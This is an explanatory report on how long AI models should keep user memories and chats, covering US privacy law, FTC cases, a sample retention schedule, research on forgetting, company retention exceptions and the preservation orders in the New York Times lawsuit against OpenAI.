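The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to have larger businesses delete their personal information. A business can refuse for several reasons, including to complete a transaction, protect security or meet a legal obligation. The act also requires businesses to disclose how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they decide. They must not keep it longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, a limit quite close to the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

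The deletion right may not cover derived memories. Loomba and Leong note that the act treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so it can regulate a system's conclusions as well as the user's own words. But the deletion right covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. If ChatGPT inferred a sleep problem from a series of late-night chats, OpenAI could argue that it created this information itself. The user could reply that an inference made entirely from the user's words is not really separate from them. The limit on how long a business may keep personal information isn't restricted to information collected from the consumer.

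The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Its 2023 case over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is the most relevant to assistant memory. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and that, when parents asked for deletion, it failed to delete the written transcripts everywhere it stored them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. A chat company would be doing something similar to what the FTC alleged about the transcripts if it deleted a conversation but kept a note made from it.

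Amazon's case involved a law limiting how long companies may keep children's data, and Amazon's promises to parents. The FTC went further in 2024 with Blackbaud, a software company that serves charities and schools. A hacker had stolen data about millions of people, including data belonging to former customers that Blackbaud no longer needed. The FTC treated keeping data for too long as an unfair practice in itself, and Blackbaud agreed to delete what it didn't need.

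Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right, and the orders bind only Amazon and Blackbaud. The Blackbaud theory may matter more for AI assistants because it doesn't depend on a broken promise. A company that plainly tells users it will keep memories until they delete them has not deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to show that keeping them causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That would be easier to show after a data breach, or for notes the user could not see.

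## Setting a retention schedule for assistant memory

The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data once they are no longer needed for their purpose, but it doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose one. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 is a useful model for writing the rule, even for those who disagree with its periods. It sorts records into classes, sets a period for each, specifies who may extend it and by how much, and requires the police to destroy the record at the end of the period unless someone extends it.

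The schedule below does the same for assistant memory. It is an illustration, and a company could reasonably choose other periods.

| Class | Default period | Clock starts | Who may extend it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences ("vegetarian", "likes short answers") | 18 months | When the user last stated or confirmed it | The user, by confirming it |
| Project facts | 90 days | When the project ends, or at the last activity on it | The user, if work resumes |
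| Health and other sensitive details | Not saved unless the user opts in, then 12 months | When the user disclosed it | The user, by renewing consent to that entry |
| Facts about other people | Until the task ends, at most 30 days | When the assistant received it | The user, for ordinary details such as a birthday. Sensitive details need the other person's consent |
| Data of users under 18 | Half the adult period; no sensitive details | As for adults | The user, once, with a parent's agreement if the user is young |
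| Content from connected apps | Until the task ends | When the assistant read it | The user, by asking the assistant to save a particular item |

### Sorting memories into classes

The 2012 Act sets retention periods mainly by offence, and lets the police keep records longer when the suspected offence is serious. A memory schedule can set periods by sensitivity instead, with the shortest periods for the most sensitive details.

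How long a fact stays true also matters. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) used a language model to generate 909 simulated users, each with two to four years of events, and labelled how long every fact remained valid. Stable facts, such as a profession, lasted from 90 days to ten years. One-off facts of middling importance lasted 15 to 90 days, and trivial ones, such as today's lunch, lasted one to ten days. The researchers found that forgetting everything at the same rate either lost the stable facts too early or kept the trivial ones too long. These lifespans come from invented biographies, so they are only a rough guide to real people. The 90-day period for project facts in the table is the top of the range for one-off facts.

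The wording of a fact is a poor guide to its lifespan. In the same data, content alone explained at most 36% of the variation in lifespan, because a fact that is permanent for one user may be temporary for another. "I'm cooking for two" might be true for years if the user lives with a partner, or for a weekend if they have a guest. Software that also looked at each user's history did better, but it still handled only 56% of test questions correctly, averaged across the types of fact. Since software can't reliably guess a lifespan for each entry, a company should probably set a retention period for each type of fact for now and let users change it.

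The legal list of sensitive data is a starting point for the third class, but it misses some things that people want forgotten. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 people in the United States about information they had given an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They described 179 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. Some were familiar, such as health, money and religion. Others were harsh judgments of oneself, moments of loneliness or despair, and quarrels with friends or colleagues. Context also mattered. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. The researchers recruited only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so the survey can't show how common such worries are.

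A company would have to apply these categories automatically, using software that makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested four language models on 1,300 messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best at finding sensitive content, caught 94% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. A wrongly flagged preference causes the user some inconvenience, whereas a missed diagnosis stays on file for 18 months, so it makes sense to tolerate more false flags than omissions.

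The other three classes borrow more directly from the police rules. A friend whose illness comes up while someone plans a dinner is in a similar position to an unconvicted person, so the default is to delete the information when the matter closes. The shorter period for children comes from the DNA and fingerprint rules in the Crime and Security Act 2010. The government never brought those rules into force, but they would have limited retention for unconvicted children to three years instead of six, except for 16- and 17-year-olds arrested for serious offences. A shorter period for children is harder for an AI company to apply than for the police, because the company often has only a rough idea of a user's age.

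The best model for data from connected apps is the rule that police must destroy DNA samples early, since they can take new ones if needed. An assistant can likewise reread a mailbox, so it has little reason to keep a copy of what it found there.

### When the clock starts

Under the 2012 Act, the duty to destroy an unconvicted person's records normally arises when the investigation or case ends. The equivalent for an assistant is the end of a project. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), a test of memory systems, says a good system should keep project decisions at least until the project ends, and stable preferences until the user changes them.

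People rarely tell an assistant that a project is over. The police have had the same trouble knowing which custody photographs to delete. The schedule therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone recording the outcome, and the date of the last activity is enough.

For most other entries, the retention period should start when the user disclosed the information, and every note that software makes from it should keep that date. Otherwise, rewriting a note would restart the period. When ChatGPT updates its note about a trip to Singapore after the user has come home, the new entry still contains old information. If a summary draws on several chats, the company can delete it when the first of them expires and write a new one from the rest.

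### How much a period leaves on file

Suppose an assistant saves two memories a day. With a 90-day limit, the number on file rises for three months and then stays at about 180, because two old memories expire each day as two new ones are saved. With an 18-month limit, the number levels off at about 1,100. With no limit, it reaches 3,650 after five years and keeps growing.

These figures are illustrative. In the study by Dash and colleagues, people with saved memories had only about 32 each, so two a day is high for a chat assistant, although an agent that reads someone's mail could easily exceed it. If 7% of the entries were special category data, as in that study, a thief who copied the file would get about 13 of those entries under the 90-day limit, and about 255 after five years with no limit.

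Exceptions to the retention limit can greatly increase the number of memories kept. If an assistant saves two memories a day, keeps one in ten permanently and deletes the rest after 90 days, it will hold 527 after five years, 365 of them permanent. A company that wants to keep few memories should therefore pay more attention to what it exempts than to whether the ordinary limit is 60 or 90 days.

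### Weighing benefit against harm

The calculation so far measures only exposure. To choose a period, a company also has to consider what the memory is good for. A simple rule is to keep an item while the expected benefit of reusing it exceeds the expected harm of holding it. Over the next month, that means keeping it while

*n × b > p × h*

where *n* is the number of times the assistant will probably use the item helpfully, *b* is the benefit each time, *p* is the chance that someone leaks or misuses it or that the assistant applies it wrongly, and *h* is the harm if that happens. The benefit should include only what the user gains over being asked again.

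Suppose an assistant stores the note "is vegetarian", and having to repeat this fact is a nuisance of one unit. If the assistant uses the note five times a month, the monthly benefit is 5. If the note carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm worth 200 units, the expected harm is 0.2. The note is well worth keeping, and still will be next month unless the user starts eating meat.

The note "Eats gluten-free" is riskier. Project Liberty, which campaigns on data rights, gives the example of an AI system that infers coeliac disease from a search for gluten-free restaurants, and the inference then affects the person's health insurance options. If the chance of harm is one in a hundred and the harm is 500 units, the expected harm is 5 units, which equals the note's expected benefit.

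Suppose a user had panic attacks after a bereavement and agreed to let the assistant remember this. In the first month, the assistant might have a 30% chance of using the note once to respond more carefully, with a benefit of 50 units, so the expected benefit is 15. The expected harm is again 5, because a partner might open the account and read the note, or the assistant might mention it in a chat about something else. If the chance of a helpful use halves every month, the expected benefit falls below the expected harm after about seven weeks. The note should therefore expire much sooner than the one about the user's diet, even though the crisis mattered far more to the user.

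The numbers here are invented, but a company can measure some of them. It can record how often its assistant uses each class of note at each age, and how often users correct the result. The Home Office had no data this good when it chose a six-year retention limit. The harm is more difficult to measure, and users probably know more about it than the company does.

The company should leave its own gains out of the calculation, because almost every note would pass the test if advertising revenue counted as a benefit. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising in their chatbots. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections the incentive to make money from what a system knows about someone "will be hard to resist".

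### Renewal on use, and why it needs a cap

GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers, has one of the few memory features with a short automatic time limit. It stores facts about a repository (the files of one software project) and about how each programmer likes to work. GitHub deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, but the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses the entry. GitHub (2026) explains that it prompts Copilot to store useful memories again to refresh their dates.

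Renewing an entry when Copilot uses it is sensible for facts about code, which Copilot can check against the current files. But the help page gives no maximum age, so if Copilot used a programmer's preference every 27 days, it could renew the entry 67 times in five years and never delete it.

Renewal on use would be a much weaker limit in a general assistant. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should forget, notes that many products put all their memories of a user into every prompt. If that counted as use, one chat a month would renew every memory. A company could count a memory as used only when it changed the answer, but this is hard to establish.

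An absolute cap solves the problem. The entry expires 28 days after its last use or, say, two years after the user disclosed the information, whichever comes first. The 2012 Act has a similar cap, since a judge can extend the period only once. For assistant memory, the user decides on extensions instead of a judge. Users should be able to renew an entry past the cap, because the information is theirs and they get most of the benefit. The cap limits only how long software can keep renewing an entry without asking them.

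Timers based on use can also delete important memories. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that removing whatever an agent has used least recently may eliminate knowledge that it rarely uses but needs to make correct decisions. A penicillin allergy might come up once in three years, so Copilot's rule would delete it after 28 days, while a preference for short answers could stay indefinitely because it is used often.

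### Reviews, notices and prompts

In the European cases, regular review could sometimes replace an end date. An assistant's user can do this review, but only if there is very little to review. An assistant could wait until some preferences are close to expiry and then show the user one short list of them, much as the police wait until records are close to expiry before applying for an extension under the 2012 Act.

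If the user ignores the list, the entries should expire, as police records in national security cases do when nobody renews them. Keeping them by default would mean storing most entries indefinitely because, as the Biometrics Commissioner found, few people respond to notices.

The company should also review its retention periods, perhaps once a year. If assistants hardly ever use project facts after 30 days, the company has no good reason to keep them for 90.

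Asking the user about each memory would in theory give them the most control, but at two memories a day it would mean 730 prompts a year. Frazier and Joseph expect that people would stop using the assistant or agree to everything, as many do with cookie notices. If users agree without reading, the prompts are worse than none, because the company can present the clicks as consent.

Xu and colleagues tested an alternative in which users choose once, at the start, which categories to protect. Their prototype, FENCE, protects all 15 categories unless the user deselects some. When a message falls into a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend the 24 hours to three days or a week, keep the conversation but leave it out of memory, or turn protection off for that chat.

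Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system on the same task. Twelve found it easier to understand what FENCE would remember, and ten trusted FENCE more. The reduction in mental effort was too small to be statistically reliable. The test lasted an hour, and all 15 had previously wanted an assistant not to remember something, so it doesn't show whether people would still like FENCE after months of use. Some participants already disliked losing a whole conversation because of one sensitive sentence, and one participant pointed out that a long chat might contain months or years of unrelated context.

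With the ordinary system, all 15 participants had to imagine that they didn't want the assistant to keep what they had just told it, but only three found the memory settings on their own. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information or stop keeping it, and two deleted the conversation.

A company should assume that many people will ask for deletion in ordinary words, and such a request can fail to delete the memory. Microsoft, for example, warns in the documentation for VS Code, its code editor, that asking Copilot's agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud only "downvotes" it, and that users have to go to GitHub's settings to delete it permanently. An assistant that can't delete a memory from the chat should tell the user so and link to the control that can.

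Users also need to know when an entry will expire. When the assistant saves one, it can show a short line such as "Saved until June 2028 as a food preference" and let the user correct the class or the period. The settings page can show the same line beside each entry, along with the chat it came from.

### What forgetting costs

A retention schedule has little value if expiry makes assistants useless. Experiments so far suggest that an assistant can lose a lot of repetitive material and still work well, but that it works much worse after losing the only copy of an important fact.

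In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave an agent simulated household tasks and let it store a record of each attempt. On average, it completed 86 of 100 tasks without memory and 97.5 with unlimited memory. With room for only 50 records, it completed 96 when it dropped the oldest record first, and up to 97.5 with other ways of choosing what to drop. But these records were about how to do chores, and many contained much the same information, so they were more interchangeable than facts about a user.

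In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) tested a system's recall of conversations. They scored each stored item on how recently and how often the system had used it, how many other items it was linked to, and how old it was. The recency part of the score halved every 90 days. They then removed the lowest-scoring 9.8% of about 27,000 items. The system's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

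This is reassuring about light pruning, but in the two-a-day example a 90-day limit would remove about 95% of what had built up after five years. The system also got most questions wrong before any pruning, so its accuracy had less room to fall than a good system's would.

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six ways of forgetting in 300 simulation runs. A mixture of methods had the highest combined score, about 0.911. That score includes privacy and cost as well as the agent's performance, so it can't show how much less useful forgetting made the agent.

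GitHub found that programmers doing real work accepted 90% of the changes its coding agent proposed when the agent had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. With memory, positive feedback on its automated code reviewer rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub compared memory with no memory, so the results show that memory confined to one project is useful, but not how much the 28-day limit reduces that benefit.

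Keeping every memory can also make an assistant less accurate. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that assistants relied substantially on outdated or withdrawn memories, and that their performance generally fell as the history grew from weeks to three months. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) measured the effect directly by leaving replaced facts active alongside the new ones. Accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points across three sets of questions, in one case from 94% to 60%.

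Li and Li don't recommend deletion, however. Their system keeps the whole history and leaves outdated facts out of an answer unless the question is about the past. For example, it would use a former employer to answer "Where did I work before?" but not "Where do I work?" When they blocked access to the outdated entries, accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points.

So a company can get most of the gain in accuracy by suppressing old entries, without erasing anything. It can't use these results to argue that deletion makes its assistant smarter. It also can't argue that accuracy requires a permanent archive, since losing the old entries reduced accuracy much less than failing to suppress them did. Deletion may reduce accuracy by more than the measured 3 to 9 points, because the system could still find some old facts in the original conversations during the tests.

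In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions two important facts in passing, such as a drug that gives them a rash, among requests about the weather and shopping. They then compressed the assistant's working memory to a fifth of its size, as a phone might have to, and asked a question that depended on one of the facts. The assistant recalled the fact 97% of the time with full memory, but only 0 to 1% of the time after compression.

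The compression methods kept what seemed important at the time, so they dropped a passing remark about a rash. With the best method, keeping 80% of the memory restored recall to about 97%, but compressing so little had little point. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping such easily overlooked facts in a separate store that people can inspect. Under the schedule above, an allergy the user chose to save would go in that store, with its own expiry date and a warning before it expires.

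An assistant's behavior after forgetting matters as much as how often it forgets. In 99% of the failures that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the assistant asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing one. This suggests that assistants should ask every user about allergies before recommending a medicine or ordering food, a simple safeguard that needs no stored personal data. It would also have protected Frazier and Joseph's imaginary user, whose agent ordered a peanut sauce without asking.

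Memory held in a model's weights fails less safely. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested one such system and found that correct answers fell from 60% for the newest material to 33% for the oldest. Invented answers rose from 33% to 52%, while responses acknowledging a gap rose only from 7% to 16%. Letting a memory fade is therefore a poor substitute for deleting it on a known date, since the user may get a confident wrong answer about their own life.

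### Four competing rules

Dorri and Zwick favour building forgetting into the system. Their proposals include deleting or aggregating chats after a set number of months, giving older entries less weight, adding a reset button, and requiring fresh consent before a company puts old data to a risky use. They also want regulators to cap retention for sensitive topics. Fixed expiry is especially valuable because it works even for people who never open the settings. But a single period for everything would repeat the mistake of the British DNA scheme, which ignored differences between cases. For example, an assistant should remember a user's allergy for more than a year but delete a note about a panic attack sooner than that.

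Most companies currently prefer indefinite memory under the user's control. This respects users' choices better than a fixed limit does, and it suits people who want a long relationship with an assistant. One of the 15 participants in the study by Xu and colleagues wanted it to "get to know me a little bit". But it depends on users finding and understanding the controls, and 12 of the 15 didn't find them even when they had a reason to look. Indefinite memory is easier to defend as an option users choose for particular entries than as the default for everyone.

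Requiring users to opt in before the assistant remembers sensitive classes of information prevents the most harmful notes from being created by default, and it fits the GDPR's rule on health data. However, such broad categories can also catch harmless notes. A participant who writes fiction wanted the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, which software could easily mistake for the writer's own. The opt-in requirement also doesn't cover the hundreds of ordinary notes that may reveal a great deal in combination.

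The remaining option is to confine memory to one project, as Copilot does with facts about a repository. GitHub switched this feature on by default for individual subscribers, as it announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Some people already try to create such boundaries themselves. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a set of interviews with users of AI companions, one person had deliberately started a new conversation so that a personal problem wouldn't follow them into the next task. Confinement would have kept the problem out of that task. But it would also keep a food allergy mentioned in a holiday project out of a chat about dinner, so a few facts need to cross the boundary with the user's permission. Confined memories also need an end date, because they can last as long as any others.

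## Handling copies that outlive a deletion request

A company can delete a memory on schedule and still keep another copy of the same words for its own reasons. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but makes exceptions for security, for legal obligations, and for chats it has already stripped of names and similar details and separated from the account. Other companies' exceptions last for years. The police cases suggest asking, for each exception, whether the company needs that particular copy, when it must be deleted, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

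| Reason for keeping | What the company keeps | Longest period | Is the copy needed? | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Claude chats that software has flagged, and their scores | 2 years; 7 for scores | Yes, during an investigation. Doubtful for a score that outlives its chat | None described |
| Human review | Gemini chats that people have read | 3 years | Yes, while reviewers work on them. Doubtful afterwards | None described |
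| Training | De-identified Claude chats, with the user's permission | 5 years | Doubtful once the user deletes the chat | None described |
| Lawsuit | ChatGPT chats covered by a court order | No fixed limit | Disputed | A judge |

### Safety flags

Anthropic's software checks chats against the company's rules on what people may do with Claude, called its usage policy. If it flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

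Some delay in erasing deleted chats is easy to defend. A fraudster could use an assistant to write scam emails and delete each chat after copying the text. If deletion erased every copy immediately, the company couldn't investigate a victim's complaint or connect several attempts by the same person.

But a flag is only a suspicion, and a novelist's questions about poison might trigger one. The nearest police equivalent is an arrest without a charge. In that case, the police can usually keep a DNA profile only if an independent Commissioner consents. Anthropic's retention terms don't require a person to confirm the flag before the two-year retention period applies.

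The seven-year score is harder to justify. Anthropic can keep it for five years after deleting the chat, when nobody can check whether the software was right. If an old score counted against the novelist in year four, she couldn't show that the chat was about a book. A score does reveal less than the chat, and it could help the company recognise a repeat offender. Anthropic could get most of that benefit by keeping only scores that a person had confirmed while the text still existed.

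Turning off chat history doesn't stop companies from using chats for safety either. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats, and chats from users who have turned off saved activity, for 72 hours. During that time it may use them to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. OpenAI keeps a copy of temporary chats for 30 days, also for safety. Google's period is much shorter than the two years Anthropic keeps flagged chats, but it applies to all of these chats, not only flagged ones. Google also keeps some data for longer to prevent fraud and abuse, without giving a limit.

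### Human review

People read a sample of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google keeps these reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them, along with related data such as language, device type and location.

Suppose the woman with epilepsy had used Gemini to write to her manager, and a reviewer had read the chat before she deleted it. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but her email might still identify her if it named her manager, employer and clinic. Disconnecting the chat could even make it harder for her to get the copy removed, because Google might not know which one was hers.

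Reviewers need the text while they assess it. After that, it is mostly useful as an example of a bad answer and a better one, and a reviewer could usually rewrite the example with invented details. Google could then delete the original within weeks.

Users can also accidentally extend the retention period. If someone with saved activity turned off submits feedback, Google collects context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, uploaded files and data from connected apps. It keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years. A complaint about a bad recipe could therefore preserve a conversation about a medical test from that morning. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

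Google warns users not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Whether OpenAI has told its users enough is in dispute. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

### Training copies

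If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep those chats in de-identified form in its training systems for up to five years. This covers only chats the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. Turning it off stops future training on all of the user's chats, and deleting a chat excludes it from future training. Neither step changes models already trained or training runs in progress.

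An advantage of this exception is that the user agreed to it. But if Anthropic won't train another model on a deleted chat, it needs some other reason to leave a copy in the training system. The need to investigate why an existing model reveals personal details, for example, could justify a locked archive for a limited time, but probably not keeping every chat for five years.

OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats is less clear, since its retention terms don't set a period for them.

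### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also alleged that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, which made users' conversations possible evidence. In its *Order* (2025) of 16 May, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded the publishers' complaint that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of ChatGPT's logs since the day the Times sued.

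In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws in many countries gave them a right to it.

By May, OpenAI still hadn't told Judge Wang whether it would set the chats aside. *Order* (Wang, 2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The duty had no end date and applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

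According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing any of their data. Private users' deleted chats, however personal, therefore had less protection than those of large companies on the Enterprise plan.

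OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order. She refused for the time being because she thought it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate or whether a sample without deleted chats would be biased, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) filed an objection with Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang. It said the publishers believed that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the chat to "cover their tracks". According to OpenAI, they had no evidence of this and had conceded that it was hard to get their articles out of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it still had tens of billions of undeleted chats that the publishers could sample, and that keeping the deleted ones as well would take months of engineering and break its promise to users.

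OpenAI had a good point about the evidence, but the publishers could not have found any if the deleted chats were gone, because undeleted chats can't show whether people who delete their chats behave differently.

A random sample of deleted chats might have settled this with much less intrusion. OpenAI's expert later found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text in 20 million chats. At that rate, ten million deleted chats would contain about 12 copies. If people who deleted their chats were ten times as likely to have obtained an article, the same sample would contain about 120. Wang couldn't have done this calculation in May 2025 because nobody knew the rate, but a court facing the same dispute now could.

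The two sides eventually agreed to end the duty, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the account users were.

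OpenAI stored the remaining data from April to September 2025 separately, and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. The agreement set no date for destroying the data. OpenAI could still be holding a chat years after an American user deleted it in June 2025, though the user might reasonably have expected it to be gone by July.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

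The publishers also wanted to read chats, which led to a separate dispute over a sample of ChatGPT logs. They first proposed 1.4 billion logs, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the chats that a search linked to the publishers' work.

In a brief that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names and account numbers doesn't make a chat about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. The users had no part in the case and no chance to object. OpenAI also cited the publishers' own estimate that only 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

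Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the reasons. Chats with no copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence because they show how people normally use ChatGPT. The smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and court-ordered limits on how the parties used the material gave users enough protection. Stein also held that the court didn't have to choose the least intrusive method.

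OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

The logs then became some of OpenAI's best evidence. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI used the 24 copies found in 20 million chats to argue that ChatGPT almost never reproduces an article. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, and the longest copied passages they identified had 29 and 43 words. This supports OpenAI's claim that nearly all the chats were irrelevant to the alleged copying. It also supports the court's view that irrelevant chats could help the defence, because they show how rare copying was.

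### Where the case stands

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against copying. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, which matches the two sets of logs combined.

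In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of evidence. Their brief accused the company of misdescribing a store of logs that it had already de-identified and could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that it compressed old logs and couldn't search them without unpacking every one. If the publishers are right, OpenAI could perhaps have found the relevant chats without giving anyone 20 million private conversations.

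The publishers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", and an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers had mischaracterised routine practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

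On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein to decide central questions in the case without a trial. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### How police and litigants obtain chats

The publishers could demand other people's chats from OpenAI because OpenAI was the defendant. Litigants can also demand an opponent's own chats. If the woman with epilepsy sued her employer for refusing to give her day shifts, the employer's lawyers could ask her for any chats about the shifts.

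OpenAI made this kind of demand of the Times when it sought the logs of ChatExplorer, a tool through which Times staff use OpenAI's models. The Times claimed the legal privilege that protects reporters' work, and Wang refused to order the newspaper to hand over the logs. OpenAI complained that she had protected the Times's private material but not that of ordinary users. The two sets of logs weren't quite comparable, because OpenAI had to remove identifying details from its users' chats. But unlike the Times, the users couldn't argue in court for their own confidentiality.

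Stein accepted that ChatGPT users had a privacy interest but gave it limited weight. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. In *S. and Marper*, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights required the police to justify keeping records even though they had obtained them lawfully.

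Police can get chats by serving a legal demand on the company, without filing a lawsuit. Google says it processes Gemini data to comply with legal process and enforceable government requests. In the United States, investigators generally need a search warrant to get the content of private messages, but they can often get basic account details with a lesser legal demand.

A company can't hand over a chat that no longer exists, so each exception to deletion gives police and litigants more time to request it. An ordinary deleted Claude chat should be gone within 30 days, but a flagged one could remain available to investigators for up to two years.

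### Why some copies should survive

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine. He deletes the chat that evening and later ends up in hospital. The company's copy may be the only proof of what the assistant wrote, and without it he might have no case.

OpenAI may still have that copy during the usual 30 days, but it tells users that its support staff can't restore a deleted chat. A fairer rule would let the man ask the company, before the 30 days run out, to preserve the chat for a claim. The same right would help his family if he died.

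Companies also need records to defend themselves, as OpenAI's use of the 20 million logs shows. But any company might be sued, and if that possibility justified keeping records, it could keep every chat forever. The Strasbourg court rejected a similar argument in Gaughran's case. A company should therefore need an actual claim, or a specific reason to expect one, before it suspends deletion. Safety investigations need a similar limit, such as requiring an active, named case.

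### Conditions for an exception

A company that keeps a copy after deletion should meet five conditions:

- Store the copy separately. If it stays in the ordinary database, the assistant might find it in a search or use it to rebuild a memory the user deleted.
- Use it only for the reason that justified keeping it. A chat held for a lawsuit shouldn't train a model or personalise an answer, and the company should log everyone who opens it. OpenAI's restrictions on the chats it kept for the Times case are a good example.
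- Set an expiry date at the start. Nobody knows how long a lawsuit will last, so a court could require the side that wants the data to justify it again every six months. If nobody applies, the company deletes it.
- Tell the user what remains, why, and until when. The best time is when the user presses delete. OpenAI published its explanation of the May 2025 order on 5 June, by which time some users had been deleting chats for three weeks that OpenAI was in fact keeping. If notice would warn a suspected fraudster, the company can delay it until the investigation ends.
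- Let someone outside the company check. In a lawsuit, the judge could appoint a lawyer to speak for users who aren't involved. For safety flags and human review, an auditor could examine a random sample of the stored chats and order the company to delete those it no longer needs. The Biometrics Commissioner already has this power over police records in national security cases.

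## Erasing a memory and everything derived from it

When no exception applies, the company has to erase the memory, which may by then exist in several versions. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code. A week later it uses the summary to write an entry in her profile. If Alice then deletes her message, the code may remain in all three. It may also remain in the search index, the previous night's backup and the database file itself, where a deleted row often stays until something overwrites it.

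### How one message becomes many records

The copying starts when a language model reads the user's messages and writes notes about them. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write the memory. The model copied the exact secret into its notes in 14 cases and mentioned the subject in 22. In a longer test, a larger model copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly.

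A model can also repeat a fact after it has stopped receiving the original message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports a chat in which the model received only the last five messages. The user mentioned living in Paris in the first message, and the model used this in an early reply. By the eighth message, the model no longer received the first message but still received that reply, so its new answer revealed the user's location again.

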